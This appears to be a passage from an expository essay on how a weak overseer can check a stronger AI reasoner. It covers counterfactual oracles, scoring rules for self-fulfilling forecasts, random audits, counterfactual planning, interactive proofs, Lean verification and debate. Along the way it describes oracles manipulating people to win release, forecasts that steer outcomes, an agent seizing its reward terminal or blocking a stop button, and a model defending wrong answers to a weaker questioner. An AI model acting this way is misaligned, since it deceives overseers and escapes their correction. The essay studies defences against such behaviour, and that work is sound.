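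They propose two remedies, and both reduce the reasoner's autonomy. The reasoner can commit itself to passing difficult tasks to a trusted and more competent decision-maker, but a limited overseer may not have one. Alternatively, a separate critic can report the confidence and be rewarded only for accuracy, so that it gains nothing from approval. Any task it scores too low then goes undone. In the experiment, the model's true accuracy was below 70 per cent on 72 of the 100 questions, so requiring 70 per cent confidence from an honest critic would have blocked most of the work.

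The critic also needs as much information as the reasoner has about the chance of success, and somebody has to score its estimates against real outcomes. The official could do that for the gate, which closes many times a year, but not for the largest storm the embankment might face.

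## Removing the incentive to influence the overseer

A critic rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from getting a design approved. But if people act on its forecasts, it can also score well by using them to influence the outcome.

### When accuracy rewards influence

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that rewarding accuracy gives a system a reason to make the world more predictable. Suppose a system forecasts the price of a building company's shares and loses points equal to its squared error. If nobody saw a forecast, next month's price would be 80 or 120 with equal probability, so the best forecast would be 100, which would always be wrong by 20 and lose 400 points. But investors trust this system so much that if it published a forecast of zero, they would all sell, the banks would stop lending and the company would fail. The price would then be zero, and the system would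 lose no points. A system that maximises its score will therefore ruin the company if it can work out how investors would react.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people hear it. A forecaster can also be rewarded for a false forecast when the forecast influences the outcome. Honest forecasts score best on average under the Brier score and other proper scoring rules, but only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

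In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecast is generally not an honest one. For example, suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20 per cent plus half of whatever chance a newspaper publishes. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 40 per cent, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The best-scoring forecast is zero, which has an expected penalty of 0.2 even though the chance of a run is then 20 per cent. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent. They showed that scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions if the forecast has limited influence, but proved that this is impossible with more than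 two outcomes.

A system could also influence the people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle and that release would earn it the maximum reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to every question.

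### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle works in four steps:

1. The overseer asks for the value of a quantity F, such as next month's share price, and the oracle writes an answer o.
2. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor affect, erases the answer with a small probability.
3. If the device leaves the answer alone, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
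4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for a source chosen in advance to report F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where E is the event of erasure, I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. If S is minus the squared error and erasure has probability ε, the expected reward for answer o is

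$$E[R\mid o]=-\varepsilon\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)+\big(E[F\mid E]-o\big)^2\Big).$$

Nobody reads an erased answer, so E[F | E, o] equals E[F | E] for every answer o, and the variance of F given E doesn't depend on o either. The oracle can reduce only the last term, so it does best by answering E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

In the share example, nobody reads an erased forecast of zero, so it can't frighten anyone. The price is still 80 or 120, and the forecast loses 10,400 points on average, compared with 400 for a forecast of 100. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade people to release it, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

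The oracle need not be an agent that pursues rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replied to a question from Paul Christiano by saying that a program that predicts the next item in a sequence would work. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine-learning terms as ordinary training on labelled examples, except that training continues while people use the system and the examples are picked at random.

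### What a 1 per cent erasure rate costs

If the device erases 1 per cent of answers, the overseer has to ask about 100 questions for each one that trains the oracle. Suppose the oracle needs 1,000 scored answers to forecast the river well. With a forecast every hour, the official would ask 8,760 questions a year and score about 88 of them, so training would take more than eleven years. Erasing 10 per cent would cut this to just over one year, but she would have no forecast for one hour in ten, and some of those hours could fall during a storm.

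Rare faults are even harder to find. If the oracle goes badly wrong on one question in a thousand, an erasure will catch such a case about once in 100,000 questions. Many cities could share one oracle and pool their scored answers, but this would help only with questions that are similar across cities.

### Limiting the answers to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they consider safe. The official could allow only "close the gate" and "leave it open". The oracle is unlikely to manipulate her with either answer. Its whole reward must also come from the current answer. Otherwise it could gain from giving a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

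Splitting a long answer between two oracles brings that danger back. Suppose the official trusts messages of at most five bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but her question has 1,024. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If she cannot check the first half before she has the second, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

The list limits how an oracle can influence people but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. If it has to name the share that will rise most, its choice may make investors buy that share. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. The design suits some questions that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund. The overseer can fund the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its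 choice turns out, even if the overseer judges this entirely subjectively.

### Auditing decisions at random

Christiano's counterfactual oversight, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, applies random selection to a system that takes actions. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that lands heads perhaps 0.001 per cent of the time. If it lands heads, a person examines the decision, possibly for hours or days. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would conclude if it landed heads, and immediately acts on that prediction.

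If a network of gates and pumps makes a million small adjustments a day, the coin would select about ten, few enough for a team of engineers to examine closely. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that if the system cannot predict the coin, the audited cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A reasoner therefore cannot be accurate only about the claims the official will check. The engineers should reach their conclusions without seeing the system's prediction, because the prediction could otherwise influence the standard they use to score it.

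Random audits still miss rare failures. If one adjustment in a million is dangerous, one happens each day, and the audits will catch one about every 274 years. Arbital's essay also accepts that even a system that predicts people very well will repeat any failure that human oversight would have allowed. More time for each case may not help an overseer who lacks the skill to recognise bad clay.

### Planning in a model that is wrong on purpose

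The designs above change which answers earn a reward. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, instead changes the model the system uses to plan. The system first learns as accurate a model of the world as it can, and its designers then alter part of that model. The system finds the best action in the altered model and carries it out in the real world.

Holtman describes an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can send it a better reward function. Making paperclips earns the agent 10 points now and at most 10 in the next step. Typing in a reward function of its own would earn it nothing now but 10^10,000 points in the next step. If the agent plans with an accurate model, it takes over the terminal. If it plans with the altered model, in which today's reward function scores every future step whatever anyone types, taking over the terminal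 gains it nothing, so it makes paperclips. For the same reason, a reasoner that planned flood defences with such a model would gain nothing by talking the official into easier criteria.

Some indirect incentives remain. The agent might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, so Holtman suggests putting it far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. In a related design with a stop button, the agent might block access to the button as a first step towards threatening people into making paperclips.

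Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle plans in a model where people always see a blank screen. In reality they read every answer, so none are lost to erasure. But the oracle never observes what people do when the screen is blank, as it can after erasures in the 2017 design. Holtman proposes learning instead from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, which gives them no more relevant information than a blank screen would. That could work for questions about hourly river levels, but there may be no comparable occasions for a question about a single large embankment.

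### Answers that arrive late or never

An automatic system can score an erased answer only if the true answer eventually appears. Asking whether a medical treatment will work, for example, is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to oracles, describes how an overseer could arrange this when asking which research team will do best. The overseer commits in advance that, if the device erases the answer, they will fund two random teams for a year and then compare them.

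The official could likewise commit to paying a panel of engineers 2 million to study the clay whenever the device erases the answer. With a 1 per cent erasure rate, this would cost 20,000 per question on average, and the other 99 per cent of the time she would get a forecast of the panel's verdict, though that verdict could be wrong. If she asks instead whether the embankment will survive the next thirty years, she will have retired before the first answer is scored.

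### When erasure is itself a clue

The oracle answers for the case in which its answer is erased, and that case may be unusual. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that an oracle may expect a hostile group to take control of its training signal, and may then give answers that suit that group.

Very low erasure rates make this worse. Suppose the device erases one answer in a million, and there is a separate one in 100,000 chance that intruders have seized the equipment and forced an erasure. Given an erasure, the probability that intruders caused it is about 91 per cent, so the oracle would earn most of its expected reward by answering as the intruders want. With a 1 per cent erasure rate, that probability is about 0.1 per cent. An overseer who erases fewer answers to save money therefore makes it more likely that any given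 erasure has an unusual cause.

People may also behave differently when they see a blank screen. Suppose the official asks how many people will drown in tonight's storm. If the screen is blank, she will evacuate the district, so the oracle correctly answers "none". She reads this, leaves everyone at home, and people drown. To get a useful warning, she would have to commit to ignoring blank screens, and people could then die if the answer really was erased.

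### Oracles that depend on one another

If the official asks a second oracle after an erasure, the first oracle's forecast has to account for how she will use the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell users not to ask again after an erasure.

Users cannot enforce that rule on everyone else. Suppose ten investment firms each have a counterfactual oracle for the same market, with separate random devices that each erase 1 per cent of answers. When one device erases an answer, investors will almost certainly still read the other nine. If those nine forecast a collapse and cause it, the tenth oracle earns its reward by forecasting the collapse too. A commenter on the post about supervised learning pointed out that this can happen when the firms do not coordinate on a single random draw. With independent devices, all ten answers to a question are erased only once in 10^20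 questions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between forecasters to remove their incentive to influence the overseer. Suppose two equally informed forecasters each predict the cost of a low and a high embankment, and an official builds the one that looks better. A single forecaster scored on accuracy could gain by steering her towards the design whose cost is easier to predict. If each forecaster is instead scored on its own accuracy minus the other's, two honest forecasters both score zero whichever design she builds, so neither gains by steering her. The paper proves that only such zero-sum competition removes this incentive, and confirms in a toy environment that the training works.

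### Accurate answers about the wrong world

A counterfactual answer can correctly predict what would happen if nobody read it, yet be wrong about what happens once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read a forecast, the company earned its basic profit. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased unread, but not on published ones. For example, it forecast 6 for a company with a basic profit of 6, but the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the forecast was published.

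Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false. This matters less for warnings, because an official who learns that the district will flood unless somebody acts can act, and be glad if the forecast then turns out wrong. The false premise matters more to an investor who wants to know what the company will really earn.

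*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) keeps the counterfactual question, which asks the system to suppose that somebody deletes its output immediately. The paper adds a second copy of the system, which judges whether revealing the answer would do harm but cannot change the answer. It also warns that if the supposition contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

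Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen after people read the answer. For the company above, only a forecast of 10.5 comes true when published, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Other questions have several answers that would come true if published, and a system that can choose among them can choose which future to bring about. Heitzig's oracle avoids this choice by reporting a range. The range starts with what happens without an answer, then adds what would happen in response to each answer already in the range. For the company, a forecast of 6 leads to 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

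Removing this incentive makes the answer vaguer. In Heitzig's example of a start-up, forecasts of a 10, 80 or 90 per cent chance of success would each prove accurate if announced. The smallest suitable answer includes 10 per cent but neither of the higher forecasts, because the chance is 40 per cent without any forecast and repeated forecasts would lower it. A version that treats all three equally reports 10 to 90 per cent, which would hardly help an investor decide.

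### Training without a stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) drop the erasures and train a predictor on a fixed dataset. They forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's published answers. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if a given forecast were published. Separate software decides what to publish, using written criteria that people can audit. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the software might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. Developers must not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, because this would again reward a version for steering events.

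Withholding a reward for influence may not be enough to prevent it. *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* argues that a superintelligent system could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if it never encountered one in training. It would also need a motive to use them, and some training methods could supply one. A commenter on the supervised-learning post described a method that scrambles a network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. In the long run, the network that survives would be one that keeps succeeding, possibly by influencing later questions. Another commenter replied that most methods in use are known to optimise each episode separately. A third thought that systems with aims extending beyond one episode could still emerge, because they might be simpler for training to find.

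Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards harm. The bound is only as reliable as those two arguments. It also covers only a single predictor, so it does not settle the case of the ten investment firms.

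## Checking a single reasoner's claim with a few tests

Scoring rules and random erasures are meant to remove the reasoner's motive to mislead. An overseer can also assume that the reasoner may try to mislead her, and choose tests that a false claim will probably fail whatever the reasoner does. Computer scientists have studied such tests, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s.

### Questions the prover cannot foresee

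In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages about a claim with a weak verifier that can pick its questions at random. The verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. In the flood case, the reasoner is the prover, and the verifier is the official or a small program she trusts.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, state the two standard requirements for a protocol, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, however the prover behaves. A useful protocol needs both, because a verifier could achieve soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything.

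Rusins Freivalds published a simple test of this kind in 1977. Suppose the flood model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the reasoner reports the product C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The official's computer can instead pick a random list t of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes about 3 million. If C is right, the two always agree. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time:

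1. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry that is not zero, say in row j and column k.
2. Fix every entry of t except the kth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dt by exactly the non-zero number in D.
3. The jth entry of Dt can therefore be zero for only one of the two values, and the random choice picks the other value half the time.

After twenty repetitions, a wrong table has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The reasoner must hand over C before the computer picks its lists, because a reasoner that knew the lists could adjust C to suit them.

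With several rounds of questions, a verifier can test much larger claims. Suppose a formula g gives the flood damage for any combination of thirty yes-or-no facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reasoner claims that the damage over all billion combinations adds up to S. Suppose also that g is a polynomial with powers no higher than d in any variable. Both parties do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p that is larger than any possible total. The sumcheck protocol then works as follows:

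1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X). It is supposed to be the total over the other 29 facts when X replaces the first one. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = S.
2. If S is false and this check passes, s must be the wrong polynomial. It agrees with the right one at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks a random number r, then s(r) is almost certainly wrong too.
3. The prover now has to defend s(r) in the same way, with 29 facts left. Each round removes one more.
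4. After thirty rounds, the verifier works out g once, at the thirty random numbers it has picked, and compares.

The verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 30d/p. If d is 2 and p is about 10^18, that probability is below one in 10^16, and the verifier has calculated g once instead of a billion times. Adi Shamir used the same technique to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, which implies that a fast verifier can check any claim a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take the computer longer than the age of the universe.

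### How many random checks are enough

The official could also pick steps of the reasoner's argument at random and check each one. If a share f of the steps is wrong, k random checks find at least one wrong step with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a false answer must be wrong in at least 10 per cent of its steps, 29 checks catch it with 95 per cent probability, whether the answer is four hundred pages long or four million. But if only one step in 10,000 is wrong, 29 checks catch it about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the overseer would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 per cent.

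An engineering report can easily fail in this second way, because one misplaced decimal point in the clay's strength is enough to make the embankment unsafe. A second reasoner could save her the search by pointing to the flaw. Without one, she needs an answer written so that any error shows up in many places.

Freivalds' test and the sumcheck protocol both spread errors out. One wrong number among the million in C affects about half of the possible lists t, and one false total makes almost every later value false. By the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), a prover can rewrite any fully formal proof so that errors spread in this way. A verifier who reads only a few random places in the rewritten proof will probably find a fault if the claim is false.

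### When the computation consults a person

Some steps in the official's decision are judgements, such as whether a wall would spoil the old town. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a passage counts as correct if a competent person would judge it correct. Theorists model such a person as a judgement oracle, which answers single questions and whose workings nobody can inspect. A theorem relativises if it stays true when prover and verifier can both consult the same oracle.

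IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and the last step of the sumcheck protocol shows why. The verifier must evaluate g at random numbers, so a fact that would normally be 0 or 1 might take the value 517,204. A formula can still be evaluated with that number. A person can judge a design that crosses the orchard or one that does not, but she cannot judge a design for which the value of "crosses the orchard" is 517,204. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

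In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol lets a verifier check every computation that uses a random oracle while asking the oracle only a few questions. The oracle answers each new question at random and repeats its answer if asked again. For any number of steps t, there is a computation of that length that no verifier can reliably check with far fewer than t questions to the oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

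A small example shows why. Suppose a rule approves a plan if the number of "yes" answers among 1,000 judgements is even.

1. The true number is odd, so the claim that the rule approves the plan is false.
2. A dishonest prover picks one judgement at random, pretends that it went the other way, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do.
3. The altered answers look just as random as the real ones, so nothing in the prover's messages reveals which answer is false.
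4. A verifier that asks the oracle 29 of the 1,000 questions finds the false one at most 2.9 per cent of the time. Otherwise it sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, and has to treat it the same way.

Few sensible decisions depend on whether a count is odd or even, and people do not judge at random. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every task, but not methods that use special properties of the task or the judge.

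### Results that survive a few wrong judgements

Chen and colleagues found two such cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if someone changes at most a share ε of the judgements. Their simplest protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of the list, a short string that would be different if any entry were different.
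2. The prover shows, by a standard method called Kilian's protocol, that it has a list which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The standard method works here because the list supplies the answers, so this step doesn't consult the oracle.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

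If more than a share ε of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent. Checking more answers lowers that chance. If fewer are wrong, the result is still right. With ε at 10 per cent, the official answers 20 questions, even if the computation relied on a million judgements. The fingerprint commits the reasoner to every answer before it learns which ones she will check, so it cannot be accurate on those alone.

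This protocol assumes that the prover cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint. This assumption is standard in cryptography, but an overseer may be less comfortable making it about a reasoner far more capable than she is. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is safe against a prover with unlimited computing power. This version takes more rounds, and it needs more judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

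It is harder to establish whether real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues think many are, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn means little. They suggest that designers could make other tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority of several people's answers. A majority protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest reasoner can put its false answers wherever they do the most damage. Suppose a result depends on each of 1,000 questions, and five people answer each one. Changing three of the 5,000 answers can reverse one majority and therefore the result. The computation tolerates less than 0.06 per cent of false answers, so the official would have to check more than 3,300 answers. Asking more people each question hardly changes the percentage tolerated.

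The protocol therefore suits decisions where no single answer matters much, such as whether residents broadly prefer one design, but not decisions where one wrong judgement among many could be fatal.

In the second case, the oracle has algebraic structure, because a low-degree polynomial gives all its answers. The computation need not be robust, and the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle about G(u), and compares the reply with F(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point, as in the sumcheck protocol.

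Someone could put a database into this form, but whoever runs it would also have to answer questions about points between the entries, and each answer can require reading the whole database. Nobody has done this for a person's judgement. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

A third way to avoid the impossibility is for the oracle to sign its answers. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), a physician or laboratory digitally signs each judgement or test result, so the prover cannot invent one. The verifier can then check the whole computation quickly, even if the computation is not robust. This saves the verifier time, but a person still has to make and sign every judgement the reasoner uses.

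Chiesa and colleagues mainly study confidentiality and prove that without signatures, no method can keep the prover's data secret for every computation. In their example, a company wants to show that a new drug molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule's structure. To order any of those tests independently, a buyer has to submit that structure, so the company must first disclose it.

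All these protocols need a description of the computation, so the verifier must know what procedure the prover should follow, even though it lacks the means to carry it out. The open problems that Chen and colleagues list include handling tasks that nobody knows how to do and testing their protocols in practice. The official has no procedure for designing the best flood defence, but she could write one for checking a design against her twelve storms and a list of requirements.

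### When the human verifier makes mistakes

The fingerprint protocol rejects after a single mismatch. If an honest reasoner's list differs from a tired judge's answers on 1 per cent of the questions, 20 checks would reject it about 18 per cent of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for such mistakes in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where the verifier is a person who does the checks herself and sometimes gets one wrong.

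Suppose a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least c. A false claim fails whenever she executes the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, so it passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

The overseer starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and she rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. She accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She also rejects the claim if she runs out of time first.

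The score behaves like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each check is at best a fair bet, because the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with a probability of at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. A gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. With a threshold of 20, the person therefore accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the reasoner adapts its answers to everything she has asked so far.

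The other guarantee concerns true claims. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest reasoner gives an adequate reply to a question. A true claim survives a round if the reply is adequate and the person checks it correctly, so its chance of surviving n rounds is at least (ac)^n, which falls with every round. In Freivalds' test q is one half, and if c is 0.9, each passed check multiplies the score by about 1.8, so the score passes 20 after six checks. But even if every reply is adequate, a true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving all six is only 0.9^6, or 53 per cent.

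Each extra check makes it more likely that a false claim will be caught, but also that a true claim will be rejected by mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, replies and checks are both about 99 per cent reliable, and the person wants to accept no more than 5 per cent of false claims and reject no more than 10 per cent of true ones. Four checks could let through 6.5 per cent of false claims. Five would let through at most 3.3 per cent and reject at most 8.9 per cent of true claims. Six could reject more than 10 per cent of true claims, so only five checks meet both targets.

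Five small checks also do better in this example than one complete recalculation, which the person would get wrong 6.2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliabilities rather than measuring them. If the recalculation is somewhat easier than they assumed, it also meets both targets.

Their other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. A schedule with one conflict fails a random check 1 per cent of the time. With c at 0.9 and δ at 5 per cent, the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row, and the guaranteed minimum chance that a sound schedule passes them all is less than one in a trillion. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less work. If she lets the conversation guide four out of five checks, she needs 1,663, because only the random checks are sure to have a chance of finding the conflict.

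Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the defender's original answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder.

| Questions | Defender and questioner | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
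|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

In a separate test, the researchers gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of these defences, and 9.1 per cent when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

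No person took part in the simulations. The questioners chose their own questions, without random checks or an evidence score, so the results do not test the theorems. They suggest that ordinary questioning is unreliable when the subject is too hard for the questioner. Haiku was useful on GPQA, but on the harder questions it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check the answers and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

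### Proofs that a computer checks in full

A computer can check every step of a proof in Lean, so nobody has to rely on samples or on a person who may get tired. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Its examples include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. No step requires judgement, so the difficulty with oracles does not arise. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, the computer rejects the proof, whereas 29 random checks would almost certainly miss the error.

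This kind of checking has become far more important because AI systems can write both the argument and its formal version. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research version of Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the proof when the company released it. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho) reports that OpenAI published an independent proof on the same day.

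A mathematician who wants to rely on this proof has to judge whether the formal statement, including its definitions of VP and VNP, matches what Valiant meant. She also has to know that the Lean code is what it appears to be. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that AI-written code is an important signal only after some tests.

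The post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. The authors have since retracted three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena rejects the conclusion some people draw, that the papers with code must be right. It also rejects the opposing argument, that Lean has had a soundness bug (a fault that could let it accept a false statement) and that AI systems exploit any weakness that earns them a reward. Xena notes that for many of the papers, nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

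In December 2026, auditors tested Lean code that a programmer had published as a proof that P = NP. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the code in isolation, ran a separate checking program on all 25 of its modules, and searched 2,757 declarations for extra assumptions and for the placeholder that stands for a missing proof. The code passed every test, and its theorems were valid, but they did not imply P = NP, so it is also necessary to check what the theorems state.

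The programmer's method solves logical puzzles by combining up to four pieces of a puzzle at a time. The theorems guaranteed an answer only if that limit could grow with the puzzle, but a proof of P = NP needed the limit to stay at four. When the auditors gave the program small puzzles with 16 variables and no solution, it finished and returned "undecided".

Even when both the statement and the proof are right, as with the Riemann hypothesis, somebody still has to explain the argument. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) calls this a separate challenge, and mathematicians differ over how much it matters. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a formal proof provides both even if nobody understands it.

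Understanding still helps people notice when a proof answers the wrong question. The auditors of the P = NP code knew which puzzles to try because they knew of earlier theorems about the limits of methods that work with four pieces at a time. Similarly, the official can read the statement "the gate closes whenever the gauge reads above four metres" and trust a computer to check that the software satisfies it, but she may need an engineer to point out that a broken gauge can read two metres during a flood.

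## Letting two reasoners argue before a weaker judge

A second reasoner could point out what the first has overlooked or concealed, if it gains by doing so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum contest based on this idea. Two equally capable AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

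### A dispute about clay

Suppose one AI system, the advocate, claims that the high embankment will survive a week under water. The other, the critic, answers that the clay beneath the eastern end will soften after three days. The advocate cites a laboratory test in which the clay stayed firm for seven days. The critic replies that the sample came from borehole 12, at the western end, where the clay is different. The official cannot judge how clay behaves under water, but she can find borehole 12 on the site map. If it is at the western end and the advocate has no further reply, the critic wins.

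The official has followed only one line of argument out of thousands, but she can draw a conclusion from it because each side had every reason to choose its best reply. If the advocate could have cited a test from the eastern end, it would have. For the same reason, a debater that abandons its answer halfway and offers a new one loses.

Developers would use such debates mainly in training, by rewarding whichever side wins. Afterward, they can ask for an answer without holding a debate. The method works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

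### Why a short debate can settle an enormous question

Suppose a flood model updates the water level once a second for 1,048,576 seconds, or about twelve days. The advocate claims that the final level is 3.8 metres, and the critic disputes this.

1. The advocate states the level halfway through the run.
2. The critic picks the half that it considers wrong. If the final level is false, at least one half must contain an error.
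3. The advocate states the level halfway through the disputed half, and the critic picks again.
4. After twenty rounds, only one second is left. The advocate claims that the level stayed at 3.100 metres while 50 cubic metres flowed into a basin of 20,000 square metres and 30 flowed out. The official works out that it rose by 20/20,000 = 0.001 metres, and rules for the critic.

Each extra round lets them settle a dispute about a run twice as long, so a thousand rounds would be enough for a run of 2^1,000 steps. However, the advocate has to state the full contents of the model's memory at the halfway point, and the official has to be able to read them. The method is therefore limited by the model's memory rather than its running time.

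This is the intuition behind the main 2018 theorem on debate, which states that optimal debate before a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

The proof is based on the number of turns in the debate. With one adviser, the official can settle questions of the form "is there a design that passes my test?", because the adviser can show her the design. With a critic as well, she can settle "is there a design that survives every storm?", because the adviser names a design and the critic names the storm most likely to defeat it. Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every" to the question, and a standard theorem shows that long enough chains of these can express every question in PSPACE. Debaters can reach this class without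 the algebra that a single prover needs, which fails when a step depends on a person's judgement.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

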